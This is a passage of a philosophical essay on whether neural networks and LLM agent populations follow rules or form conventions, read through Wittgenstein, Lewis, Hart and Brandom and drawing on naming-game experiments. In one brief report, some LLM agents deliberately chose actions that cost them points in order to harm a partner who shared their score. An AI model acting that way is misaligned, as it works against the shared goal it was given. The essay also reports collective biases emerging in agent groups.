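Two pairs of networks can do equally well on new combinations even if one pair uses a code that a person could write out as a small dictionary and the other uses a code with no such structure. Success therefore shows that the networks can handle new cases as the researchers wanted, but not how they do it.

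Later work has not settled whether the usual measures are valid. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) also found that higher scores on them did not always go with better results on new combinations. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 publications, lists their validity among the field's open questions, along with which features of language can be measured in such codes.

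*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) examines how learners extend a word beyond the examples that taught it. Vera taught artificial agents nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", by pairing them with pictures. All the agents used the same image network with fixed weights. They learned a word easily if it stood for one ordinary category, and nearly as easily if it covered two categories that the network represented as similar. If the network represented the two categories as very different, accuracy fell almost to chance. Vera also tested pairs of categories that were related in meaning but visually different in the network's representation, or the reverse. Accuracy was higher for the visually similar pairs, and relatedness in meaning had no detectable effect.

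This fits Wittgenstein's remark that the pupil might naturally understand the order differently from other people. How Vera's agents continued from the examples depended on both the examples and what their shared image network already represented as similar. Several agents that had learned from different pictures could come to agree on the words, but mostly because they shared this network, and agreeing did not noticeably change how they represented the pictures.

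### What a reward can and cannot correct

Even if A-BOT and Q-BOT had succeeded on all 64 objects, their behaviour would also have fitted a quus-like code that works the same way for those objects but differently for a fifth colour. People's behaviour also fits more than one rule, so this alone cannot show that networks follow no rule.

The more serious difficulty is that the people who ran the test supplied the standard for a correct answer, as they did for the language models that failed at long additions. When the last pair of networks failed on a new object, Q-BOT had usually asked the right question and A-BOT had given a wrong answer. For instance, when asked about colour, A-BOT might name a colour the object did not have. Neither network does anything to show that it treats such answers as errors, because training is over by then and a wrong answer has no consequences for either of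 them.

During training, the networks lose their reward when they answer wrongly, but they can win it while misusing the code. Suppose two players of Lewis's game have settled on 1 for A and 2 for B, and each slips independently in 10% of rounds. In 81% of rounds neither slips and they win. In 18% exactly one slips and they lose. In the remaining 1% both slip and they win. When the state is A, for example, the sender sends 2 and the receiver treats 2 as meaning A. The learning rule then makes both slips slightly more likely in future, just as it would have strengthened the correct choices.

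When only one player mistakenly departs from the code, both get nothing. An observer could tell which player made the mistake, but the reward does not contain that information. It favours pairs whose behaviour fits together, so the players would earn as much as before if both gradually switched to the opposite code.

### The claim that two networks play a language game

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, disagree with this assessment of reward. They mainly ask whether networks that have learned no human language will develop signals about themselves, and they do not claim that the networks are conscious. They also argue that the code their networks invent meets the criteria for what Wittgenstein called a language game, a rule-governed activity in which signs have their use.

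In their experiment, two networks play episodes of ten steps. Each has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2 and which it sees only at the start, and a second number between 0 and 5, called its context. At every step, each network sends one of seven symbols, one of which stands for silence, and gives one answer about its own state and one about its partner's. The correct answer about the partner is the remainder after dividing this sum by 3:

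partner's state + own context + number of the step

If the partner's state is 2, the network's own context is 4 and the step number is 3, the sum is 9 and the correct answer is 0. A network with no information about its partner's state can be right only a third of the time. The two networks share a reward that depends on both answers, and in the main experiments each also receives a small penalty for signaling.

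Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of networks. The networks answered correctly about their partner 91.1% of the time with messages, and 33.3% of the time when the researchers replaced all messages with silence. No two pairs assigned the symbols to the states in the same way. When the researchers combined senders and receivers from different pairs, the messages made results worse in 51 of 90 combinations. One would expect this from Lewis's game, since a code that works perfectly between two players may be useless or misleading to a third.

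The researchers had kept back contexts 6, 7 and 8. When the networks were tested on these, the messages still carried the sender's state, but the answers were close to chance. A person who understood that the context has to be added could have handled 6 easily. But the result is weak evidence that the networks lacked this understanding, because each context reached them as a separate switch, and nothing connected the switch for 6 with the number six. A person given the same unlabelled switches would not have known what to do with a new one either.

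Wu and Xiao list three criteria for a language game: regular use, public criteria of correctness, and a place in a coordinated activity. The results support the first and third reasonably well. For the second, Wu and Xiao answer Wittgenstein's worry about the man who writes "S" in his diary. A network's state is private, but its partner's answers show whether the symbol for that state worked, so the sender's own impression is not the only check. They write that "Task reward supplies this practice."

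The use of the symbols is publicly checkable by Wu and Xiao, who can see both states and wrote the formula for a correct answer, but the networks cannot check it themselves. At each step a network receives its context, the step number and its partner's last symbol. At the first step it also receives its own state. It never receives the reward, which the training program uses to adjust the weights and which no longer affects the networks after training. A receiver never gets the sender's state, so it has nothing to compare the symbol with, and neither network is told whether its answer was right.

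A defender might reply that a language game does not need explicit criticism. In Wittgenstein's simplest example, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him one. They have no word for "wrong", and if the assistant brings a beam, perhaps it is enough that the building does not go up. But the builder can also see the beam and send his assistant back for a slab, which the networks cannot do. Reward acts on them more like natural selection, which can favour bird alarm calls that work even if no bird treats a false alarm as a mistake.

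One of Wu and Xiao's results does look like correction. In this version, each network also received a copy of its own last symbol at every step, and a quarter of the time the program replaced that copy with a random symbol. After a replacement, the sender was about 12 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. The effect had the same direction in all ten pairs, although two hardly ever responded. It disappeared in networks trained with copies of symbols from a different episode, so it was not a reaction to just any additional input. The new message also helped the partner. When the researchers forced a mismatch at step 2, the message that followed made the partner about 8 percentage points more accurate than an unrelated symbol from the same sender did. In another version, where a sender's state could change during an episode, senders switched to the symbol for the new state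 instead of repeating the old one.

These networks can detect when the symbol sent differs from the one they selected, much as a typist notices a wrong letter on the screen, but not when they selected the wrong symbol. If a network whose state is 2 selects the symbol it normally uses for 1, the copy will match its selection and nothing will prompt it to signal again. The network's only standard is its own selection, so, like the diarist, it has nothing to show that what seemed right was wrong.

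The networks also do not correct each other. Altering a symbol changed the partner's tendency to speak by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In a version where both networks' symbols arrived unlabelled and in random order, altering the other network's symbol made a network 7 percentage points more likely to speak, while altering its own made it 24 points more likely. The 7-point effect may be a reaction to the other's message, or the network may sometimes have confused the two symbols. Either way, the symbols carry information about the sender's own state, and Wu and Xiao found none that served as an objection.

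Wu and Xiao report that Nikolaus added a channel to a signalling game so that the receiver could indicate that it had not understood. The codes then worked better for new cases, though they became less compositional. This is closer to correction, because one network reacts to another's use of a symbol, but the receiver still cannot indicate that the sender has used the wrong symbol. In work by Vital and colleagues (2025), senders repeated information in advance to protect it against noise, without detecting whether anything had gone wrong.

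Wu and Xiao acknowledge that their networks may merely act in accordance with a rule. They write that whether one says the networks follow it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the structural facts are the same either way. Someone like Kusch would also want to know whether either network ever rejects what the other has done. An experiment could look for such rejection by showing the receiver the sender's state at the end of each episode, then observing whether the receiver treats a sender that has used the wrong symbol any differently.

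## Naming conventions among language-model agents

In a naming game, both players see immediately whether they chose the same name, whereas Wu and Xiao's networks got no feedback on whether an answer was right. Luc Steels, an AI researcher, devised the game in the 1990s to study how a group could come to share a vocabulary without anyone in charge. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues reduced it to a few rules in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), and the experiments with language models build on their version.

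### Six rounds with four agents

Each agent keeps a list of names for one object, and all the lists start empty. A round goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker says a name from its list, picked at random. If the list is empty, it invents a name.
3. If the hearer has that name on its own list, the round succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
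4. If the hearer does not have the name, the round fails, and the hearer adds it to its list.

A short game with four agents might go like this:

| Round | What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 invents "bako" and says it to 2. Failure. | bako | bako | empty | empty |
| 2 | 3 invents "timu" and says it to 4. Failure. | bako | bako | timu | timu |
| 3 | 2 says "bako" to 3. Failure. | bako | bako | timu, bako | timu |
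| 4 | 3 happens to pick "bako" and says it to 1. Success. | bako | bako | bako | timu |
| 5 | 1 says "bako" to 4. Failure. | bako | bako | bako | timu, bako |
| 6 | 4 happens to pick "bako" and says it to 2. Success. | bako | bako | bako | bako |

After round 2, each name has two users and neither has an advantage. In round 4, agent 3 could just as easily have said "timu". Agent 1 would then have added it to its list, each name would have been on three lists, and either could still have won.

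Baronchelli and colleagues prove that a population playing by these rules always agrees in the end. Whatever names are on the agents' lists, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same name every time. The hearer adds the name the first time if it lacks it, and the second time the round succeeds and both agents delete their other names. With four agents, this takes six rounds. If the probability of such a run is always at least p, where p > 0, the probability that the population still disagrees after k runs of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

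In simulations with 1,000 agents, the number of names in circulation peaked at about 500, and then one name took over quite suddenly. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.5, so ten times as many agents need about 32 times as many rounds. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) explain in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* that most early successes happen between agents that have already met.

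These agents consist of a list and four rules. They keep no record of who said what or how often a name has worked, and they have no concept of agreement. So a population's convergence on a common name is not by itself evidence that its members follow a rule, and experiments with language models need evidence beyond convergence to show that they do.

### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024). A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

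Before each choice, an agent received a prompt with the rules and a record of its last five interactions, including both players' letters and the points. The prompt presented the task as picking a letter for "Player 1" in a 100-round game with "Player 2". It did not mention a population or that the partner kept changing, and agents earned nothing for agreement beyond the pair. The program shuffled the list of letters every time, so agents could not match by choosing whichever came first.

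Populations of every model went from nearly random choices to agreement on one letter by about population round 15, except those of Llama 2, which took longer. (In the group's later papers, a population round is as many interactions as there are agents, which would make 15 rounds 360 interactions here.) Populations of Llama 3 also agreed when they had 200 members, or when the agents could choose from the whole alphabet. But with the whole alphabet they always settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly preferred before they had played, and they needed very little interaction to agree on it.

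### How populations came to favour one letter

In games with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with choosing each letter with equal probability. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured what an agent does after each of the four possible outcomes of its first interaction, which are equally likely. An agent that had matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Averaged over the four outcomes, agents chose M 48.7% of the time, so there was still no sign of a preference.

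It appeared at the third interaction. In the table, "M–Q" means the agent chose M and its partner chose Q. The right side shows the same records with the letters swapped.

| Record | Chooses M next | Swapped record | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
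| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

If the agents treated the two letters alike, the percentages in each row would be equal. M's is higher in every row, and averaged over all eight records the agents chose M 56.3% of the time. The difference is greatest after two failures. If two agents mismatch and both switch, they only swap letters, so they mismatch again if they meet again. After the second failure, one chooses M with a probability of 84.8% and the other with a probability of 54.9%. The probability that they match on M is 0.848 × 0.549, or about 47%, and the probability that they match on Q is 0.152 × 0.451, or about 7%. From then on, agents meet M more often, succeed with it more often and have more reason to repeat it.

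Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because it emerges in groups whose members seem unbiased when tested alone. Every copy already tended to react differently to the two letters, but an empty memory did not trigger this tendency. The interaction was therefore necessary for the bias to appear, and testing one agent before the game would not have predicted the result. The bias was weaker in some models. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40 runs and on Q in the other 14.

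Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how group size affects this bias in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used word pairs that are sensitive to social bias, and each population consisted of copies of one model. Single agents of four different models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Sometimes a group reversed its members' preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

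In small groups, a few chance matches can decide which word the group adopts. Chance matters less as groups grow, and beyond a certain size every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A large population of copies may therefore have to interact to reach a convention, even though their shared training has already determined which one.

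### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They gave every agent a memory in which everyone had always used the same letter, then added a "committed minority" that always used the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when the population had settled on the minority's letter.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
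|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. The thresholds for models vary far more, and one of them, 67%, is a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter Q without any committed agents.

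In these experiments, the uncommitted agents change letters because their records of the last few interactions fill up with mismatches. The committed agents offer no arguments, and the others don't know that a committed minority exists. Similarly, a newcomer to a country may start using an unfamiliar greeting after hearing it repeatedly, without deciding that the old one was wrong.

In real systems, agents usually interact with only some of the others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. To save computation, they replaced live language models with tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models. The tables give the probability of choosing each word for every possible record of an agent's last five interactions. With two words, an interaction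 can go four ways, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full records. Simulations with these tables had closely matched populations of live models.

For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long. Restricting who could meet rarely changed which word won, but it did when GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he". With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each agent had four neighbours.

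Some populations agreed only because their members had fixed neighbours. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction. Agents that keep the same neighbours can form a local habit that then spreads, but constant mixing disrupts these habits.

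Passaro and colleagues also varied where they placed the committed agents. On the network where connections were most unevenly distributed, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few connections. Whether a convention survives therefore depends heavily on who talks to whom, even if the agents are otherwise alike.

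### Did the agents invent anything?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to the original experiment. One is that the researchers built agreement into the game. Barrie and Törnberg say that a line in the simulation code makes agents drop every name except the last one that matched, as in step 3 of the minimal game. This makes a later match on that name more likely, regardless of what the language model contributes.

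According to the original paper's methods section, however, each agent receives a record of its last five interactions and can choose any letter on the list. Only the theoretical model used for comparison deletes names. The measurements fit this description. Agents that had matched on Q and then met a partner that chose M had both letters in their record. Agents also repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time, whereas they would have repeated it every time if it had been the only letter left.

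But in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) do not deny the charge. They write that the rule for updating names is integral to the naming game and "is implemented accordingly". This leaves it unclear whether the language-model agents were subject to the rule. Even if they were, deleting names would not explain why M won every time with Llama 3.1, since the rule treats all names alike.

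Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is data leakage, which occurs when a test resembles something in a model's training data. That data probably includes descriptions of coordination games and how they usually end, so the models may be reproducing a known result. To check, they showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the outcome correctly. GPT-4.1, for example, answered that players would lock in to their first successful choice.

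Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this advice would prevent a population from agreeing. If agents 1 and 2 match on "bako", agents 3 and 4 match on "timu", and all four always repeat the word they matched on, the two pairs will never agree. The models were describing a game between two players. When the researchers asked eight models directly, five times each, the models always answered that they faced a single opponent, not a population. The researchers also argue that if models were reciting a known ending, a committed minority could not overturn a convention, and different models would not favour different letters.

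The reply shows that no agent needs to know the population's outcome in advance, but it is less convincing about the agents' strategy. Repeating a letter after a success and switching after a failure is enough for a population to reach agreement and for a minority to reverse it, and a model could easily have learned this strategy from human writing. So training may well explain why the agents try to match and how they do it, but they can't learn from it which letter the others will use. In the two-letter games, Claude's populations sometimes settled on one letter and sometimes on the other.

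Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people are in a similar position. Economics students, who have read about such games, are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts, but they are still coordinating. Leakage matters a great deal to whether the agents are independent of people, but someone who learned a strategy from others can still use it.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf tested for leakage by changing familiar games so that the well-known result was no longer the best one for the player. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and a refusal normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for refusing, which made it better to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of twelve models used 40 as its cutoff. Another, Qwen3-32B,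 accepted offers of 33 and 37 but refused lower ones, much as people do under the normal rules. Remembered results can therefore influence how a model plays. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage may be a problem in the ultimatum game, and say they chose a game with equivalent options partly to avoid it.

Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Conventions formed in most or all runs for ten of the twelve models, although the description of this game doesn't mention deleting names. All the agents initially saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw them in a different order, agents running on seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Agents running on the eighth model failed to agree in one of three runs. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents rely largely on a shared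 preference among the names, but also negotiate when that preference helps less.

The results depended on wording that should not matter. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same information. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 never formed one until Bin Tareaf told the agents they were self-interested, and then it always did. The finding that language models form conventions is reasonably robust across models, but it may not hold for a particular model and prompt.

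### Lewis's definition of a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues use "convention" for a pattern that a whole community shares and that everyone expects when two or more actions would do equally well. The definition in Lewis's *Convention*, which they cite, is more demanding. It concerns a situation that keeps recurring in a population whose members have roughly the same interests in it, as drivers do when they meet on a road. A regularity such as driving on the right is a convention if, in almost every case:

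- almost everyone conforms to it (conformity);
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform (expectation);
- almost everyone prefers that each further person conform, provided that almost everyone else does (conditional preference);
- there is another regularity, such as driving on the left, that they would prefer in the same way if almost everyone conformed to that one instead (alternative);
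- all of this is common knowledge, which roughly means that everyone has reason to believe it, has reason to believe that the others do too, and so on (common knowledge).

The populations clearly meet the condition of conformity. After a population has settled on M, practically every agent says M.

There is also some evidence that agents act on expectations. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash play a naming game on networks where each had three neighbours. They compared the agents' choices with two theories of learning. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats whatever has paid best on average. In "fictitious play", she predicts her partner's next choice from how often partners have made each choice before, so that:

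expected points for a letter = 100 × its share of partners' past choices − 50 × (1 − that share)

Suppose an agent has chosen M four times, each time with a partner who chose Y, and P once, with a partner who also chose P. It lost 50 points each time it chose M, gained 100 when it chose P, and has never tried Y, so a reinforcement learner would choose P. In fictitious play, the agent expects its next partner to choose Y with probability 0.8 and P with probability 0.2. Y is then worth 100 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = 70 points and P is worth 100 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.8 = −20, so the agent would choose Y. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert report that fictitious play fit the agents' choices well, and infer that the agents adapt based on beliefs about their partners.

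The agents' choices are what one would see if they expected their partners to go on as before, but the choices do not establish that they do. The prompt told the agents to choose the letter most likely to succeed given their recent history, so they were at least partly doing as instructed. A table of probabilities can also play the game just as a live model does, without expecting anything. But someone could make the same kind of table from the choices of a person who does have expectations, so the table does not show that the agents have none.

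Even if the agents do form expectations, it is doubtful that they form the right ones. Lewis requires each member of a population to expect the others to conform, but the models that Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned believed they were playing against one person. An agent that says M because "Player 2" has been saying M will have a correct expectation about each partner, but it expects nothing of the population because it mistakes all its partners for a single player.

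But the researchers asked their question before play began. In the experiments with people, several participants said they had guessed at some point that they were no longer playing with the same partner. Agents might guess this too after a run of inconsistent answers, although a single changeable partner would explain those just as well. Researchers could easily test this by asking the agents again after 20 rounds. They could also easily tell agents from the start that they belong to a population.

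Conditional preference is harder to assess. The points give both players the same interest in matching, and agents mostly act accordingly. But the points exist only as numbers in the agent's text, and Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent. Some even chose an action that lost them points in order to harm their partner, although both players always get the same score. Such an agent either has misunderstood the rules or lacks the preference that the rules assign to it. In Lewis's account, members also care whether others conform with one another, and an agent that knows of only two players cannot have a preference about that.

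The condition that a convention have an alternative seems the easiest to meet, since any letter would work if everyone used it. This holds even though some letters win more often than others, just as driving on the left would still work if more people found it natural to drive on the right. Llama 3.1 may be an exception. Based on the points, its agents should have preferred to keep using Q as long as everyone else did, but they drifted away from it, so they may not have had a second convention available in Lewis's sense.

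Common knowledge is clearly missing. An agent sees only its own last five interactions, so it has no reason to believe that there is a general practice, let alone that others believe there is one. Drivers, by contrast, see other drivers keeping to the right and know that others see it too. This gap matters even if Lewis asks too much, as one might object. People who have never heard of a foreign language have linguistic conventions without knowing that there are alternatives, but unlike the agents, they do know that their neighbours speak as they do.

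So if one grants that the agents have expectations, the populations have conventions as Flint Ashery and colleagues define them, but not as Lewis does. They fall short of Lewis's definition mostly because the researchers withheld information from the agents, so this result reflects the experiment more than what language models can do. Even Lewis's definition does not require anyone to criticise a person who departs from the convention.

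### A debt to Wittgenstein?

Flint Ashery and colleagues write that their approach "builds on Wittgenstein's general model of linguistic conventions", in which repeated interactions lead two players to agree. The *Philosophical Investigations* does not contain such a model. Its builder and assistant already share the word "slab", and Wittgenstein imagines that children learn such words through training. He does not explain how a group without any words would settle on one. The experiment's points, equally good options and expectations about a partner are much closer to David Lewis's account of convention, which the researchers also cite.

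The naming game fits Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word depends on what people do with it, because it shows how a use can spread without a definition or an authority. The version by Baronchelli and colleagues resembles Wittgenstein's builder's game. They suppose that a speaker might name an object because she wants it, and that the hearer then hands it to her. If he does not know the name, she can point to the object or fetch it herself.

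In the experiments with language models, the prompt calls M and Q actions, and they do not name anything. Wittgenstein says in remark 49 that naming something is not yet a move in a language game, just as putting a chess piece on its square is not yet a move in chess. Agents that have settled on M can use it to match each other, but they never use it to ask for something or describe something.

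## Correction, and what makes a convention a rule

Once every agent in a naming game says M, an agent that says Q loses points, and so does its partner. Whether it has also done something wrong depends on how the other agents regard the pattern. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of the difference between a shared habit and a rule in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

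Hart describes an observer who watches traffic lights without asking what drivers think they are doing. He learns that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, much as he might learn that dark clouds mean rain. He also learns that drivers who don't stop often get hooted at or fined. He takes an external view of the rule, while the drivers take an internal view. They treat the red light as a signal to stop, which gives them a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't, themselves included. The observer could predict the drivers' behaviour perfectly and still leave out the reasons the light gives them.

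Hart argued against the theory that laws are commands backed by threats. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* explains that, on this theory, legal authority is no different from an armed robber's. The robber's threat obliges his victim to hand over her money, but she has no obligation to do so. An obligation requires a rule, which sets a standard and justifies the penalty for falling short of it.

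Hart did not think that accepting a rule requires a feeling of compulsion. This makes his account easier to apply to machines, since nobody knows whether they feel anything. He also recognised that some members of a society take the external view themselves and obey only because they expect trouble otherwise. The agents that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied may be like this, since they seemed to choose letters by forecasting their partners' choices. A driver could likewise treat a red light as a sign that the other cars are about to stop.

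### Gilbert's eight conditions

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert developed Hart's account into eight conditions for a social rule, and Kusch accepts them as adequate. Every member of the group has to meet all eight. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a population of language-model agents that has settled on M.

| Each member of the group... | In the naming game |
|---|---|
| regularly does the action in the circumstances | Met. Practically every agent says M. |
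| has a critical, reflective attitude to this pattern | No evidence. The prompt mentions only "Player 2", so agents have little reason to think there is a general pattern. |
| treats the pattern as a standard for criticising members' behaviour | No evidence. Agents use past letters to choose their own next letter. |
| regards a member's departure as a fault open to criticism | No evidence. An agent's record shows that two letters differed, but not that either was a fault. |
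| criticises members who depart, and puts pressure on those who threaten to | Impossible. The only thing an agent can send its partner is a letter. |
| believes that every member has a claim on every other to conform, and may therefore apply pressure | Very doubtful. Asked before play, the models said they faced one opponent. |
| uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" to criticise and make demands | Impossible between agents, for lack of a channel. |
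| feels that members are in some sense bound to conform | Unknown. Agents do give up the letter after enough mismatches. |

Taken literally, the list is too strict for many human rules. Standing on the right of an escalator is a rule in London, even though plenty of Londoners say nothing when somebody blocks the left. Kusch himself asks how much of this picture we can give up and still speak of a rule. A reasonable minimum might be that some members sometimes object when others depart from the convention, and that the rest generally consider those objections justified. The naming-game population does not meet this minimum, because the game gives agents no way to object. The same models might well criticise one another if they could exchange messages.

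The 50 points an agent loses after a mismatch differ from criticism in two ways. Like the reward in the signalling games, the loss applies equally to both players, even if one of them did what everyone else does. And the program that runs the game deducts the points, so the partner cannot explain the loss or waive it because the agent had a good excuse.

In one experiment with committed minorities, six committed agents made the other 42 abandon the convention M. If losing points amounted to being told that one is wrong, then those six corrected 42 agents who were following the convention. It is more natural to say that the 42 adapted when a different choice began to earn points. Similarly, a $20 parking fee and a $20 parking fine take the same amount from a driver, but only the fine implies that the driver should not have parked there.

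### Brandom on regularities and sanctions

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that there is no standard of correctness where nobody treats performances as correct or incorrect. He rejects "regularism", the view that acting correctly is just conforming to a regularity. Suppose a population has said M in each of its last 360 interactions. Its record fits both "always say M" and "say M 360 times, then say Q". An agent that says Q next breaks the first pattern but follows the second. This is the problem of plus and quus applied to a group, and it remains until something determines which pattern is the correct one to follow.

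Brandom also rejects the opposite view, "regulism", on which following a rule always means consulting an explicit formulation of it. On that view, each rule needs another to interpret it, which is the regress that Kripke's sceptic exploited. Brandom concludes that norms must exist in what people do before anyone states them. They exist there when members of a community treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, which they can do without words. Brandom calls these ways of treating performances normative attitudes. In his example, people must show a leaf from a certain kind of tree to enter a certain hut, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one. The beatings express the norm, even though this community has no words to state it.

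In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) draws on Brandom to argue that treating a performance as wrong means taking the speaker to be answerable for what she said, so that others may challenge her and she has to adjust if they are right. This is more than classifying, since a spam filter sorts messages into good and bad without holding anybody answerable. Sambrotta thinks that language models conform to patterns in text without being answerable in this sense, mainly because training gives them statistical associations, whereas children learn by being corrected as participants in a practice. This contrast may be right about training, but it leaves open how agents treat one another afterwards. If norms depend on how members of a group treat one another, as Brandom says, then how each member learned to speak cannot by itself determine whether the group has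 norms.

The main objection to Brandom is that sanctions can be mistaken. Suppose that in poor light the guards beat a man who did show the right leaf. If acting wrongly meant getting beaten, he would have acted wrongly, and no beating could be undeserved. We cannot solve this by appealing to what the guards are generally disposed to punish, because their past beatings also fit many patterns. A second group could punish the guards for undeserved beatings, but its behaviour would raise the same question. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi concluded that Brandom fails by his own criteria, which were to stop the regress of rules without reducing norms to regular behaviour.

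Brandom replies that entering the hut without a leaf is wrong because punishment would be appropriate, whether or not anyone punishes. He accepts that "appropriate" is itself a normative word, because he never meant to define norms in non-normative terms. A sanction may even be only a change in what someone is entitled to do. If the man who entered without a leaf may no longer attend the weekly festival, his punishment exists only because the others would treat his attending as wrong. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, argues along these lines that Brandom can answer Hattiangadi by combining a correct understanding of sanctions with the view that normative words make explicit what is already implicit in practice.

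This reply avoids the regress, but it means that norms cannot be defined by counting punishments. An experimenter with a complete list of who penalised whom would still not know whether any penalty was deserved. She would have to look at how the agents treat the penalties, for example whether they ever object to an undeserved one.

*Metanorms*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for norms about how to respond to violations, come close to this. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), which deals with punishment strategies among language-model agents, draws on his idea that members should also punish those who fail to punish. Such a rule increases punishment without making it more accurate. If members penalise everyone who does not join in, a mistaken beating becomes harder to stop. On Brandom's account, members must also be able to object to a punishment.

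### Norms that researchers or agents introduced

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) describes simulated agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents were slow to connect them with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned to avoid the poisonous one even faster, because they had more practice in enforcing and obeying. The researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, and the agents had no language in which to give reasons. An agent could therefore punish an offender for the reward without regarding the offender as having done anything wrong.

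Language models let agents discuss norms. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren and colleagues (2024) placed agents in a simulated town and gave them software for creating, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms. Some agents acted as "norm entrepreneurs" and introduced norms, which others picked up from conversation and from watching people in the town. Conflicts became less common. Agents could give reasons for the norms, and the pressure to conform came from talk rather than fines. But the software had already instructed each agent to look out for norms and plan accordingly. The experiment therefore shows that models can carry out such a procedure, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would treat anything as a norm without it.

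In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can discover a norm from how others enforce it. Two background agents running on GPT-5-nano discuss exam questions with a newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B. The background agents know a norm and follow it. If the newcomer's message follows it too, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer. If not, they reply only "No response."

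The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary norms so a newcomer could not know them from training. One was to write more than 400 words, and another was to replace "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The background agents did the sanctioning, as the protocol required, and never gave reasons.

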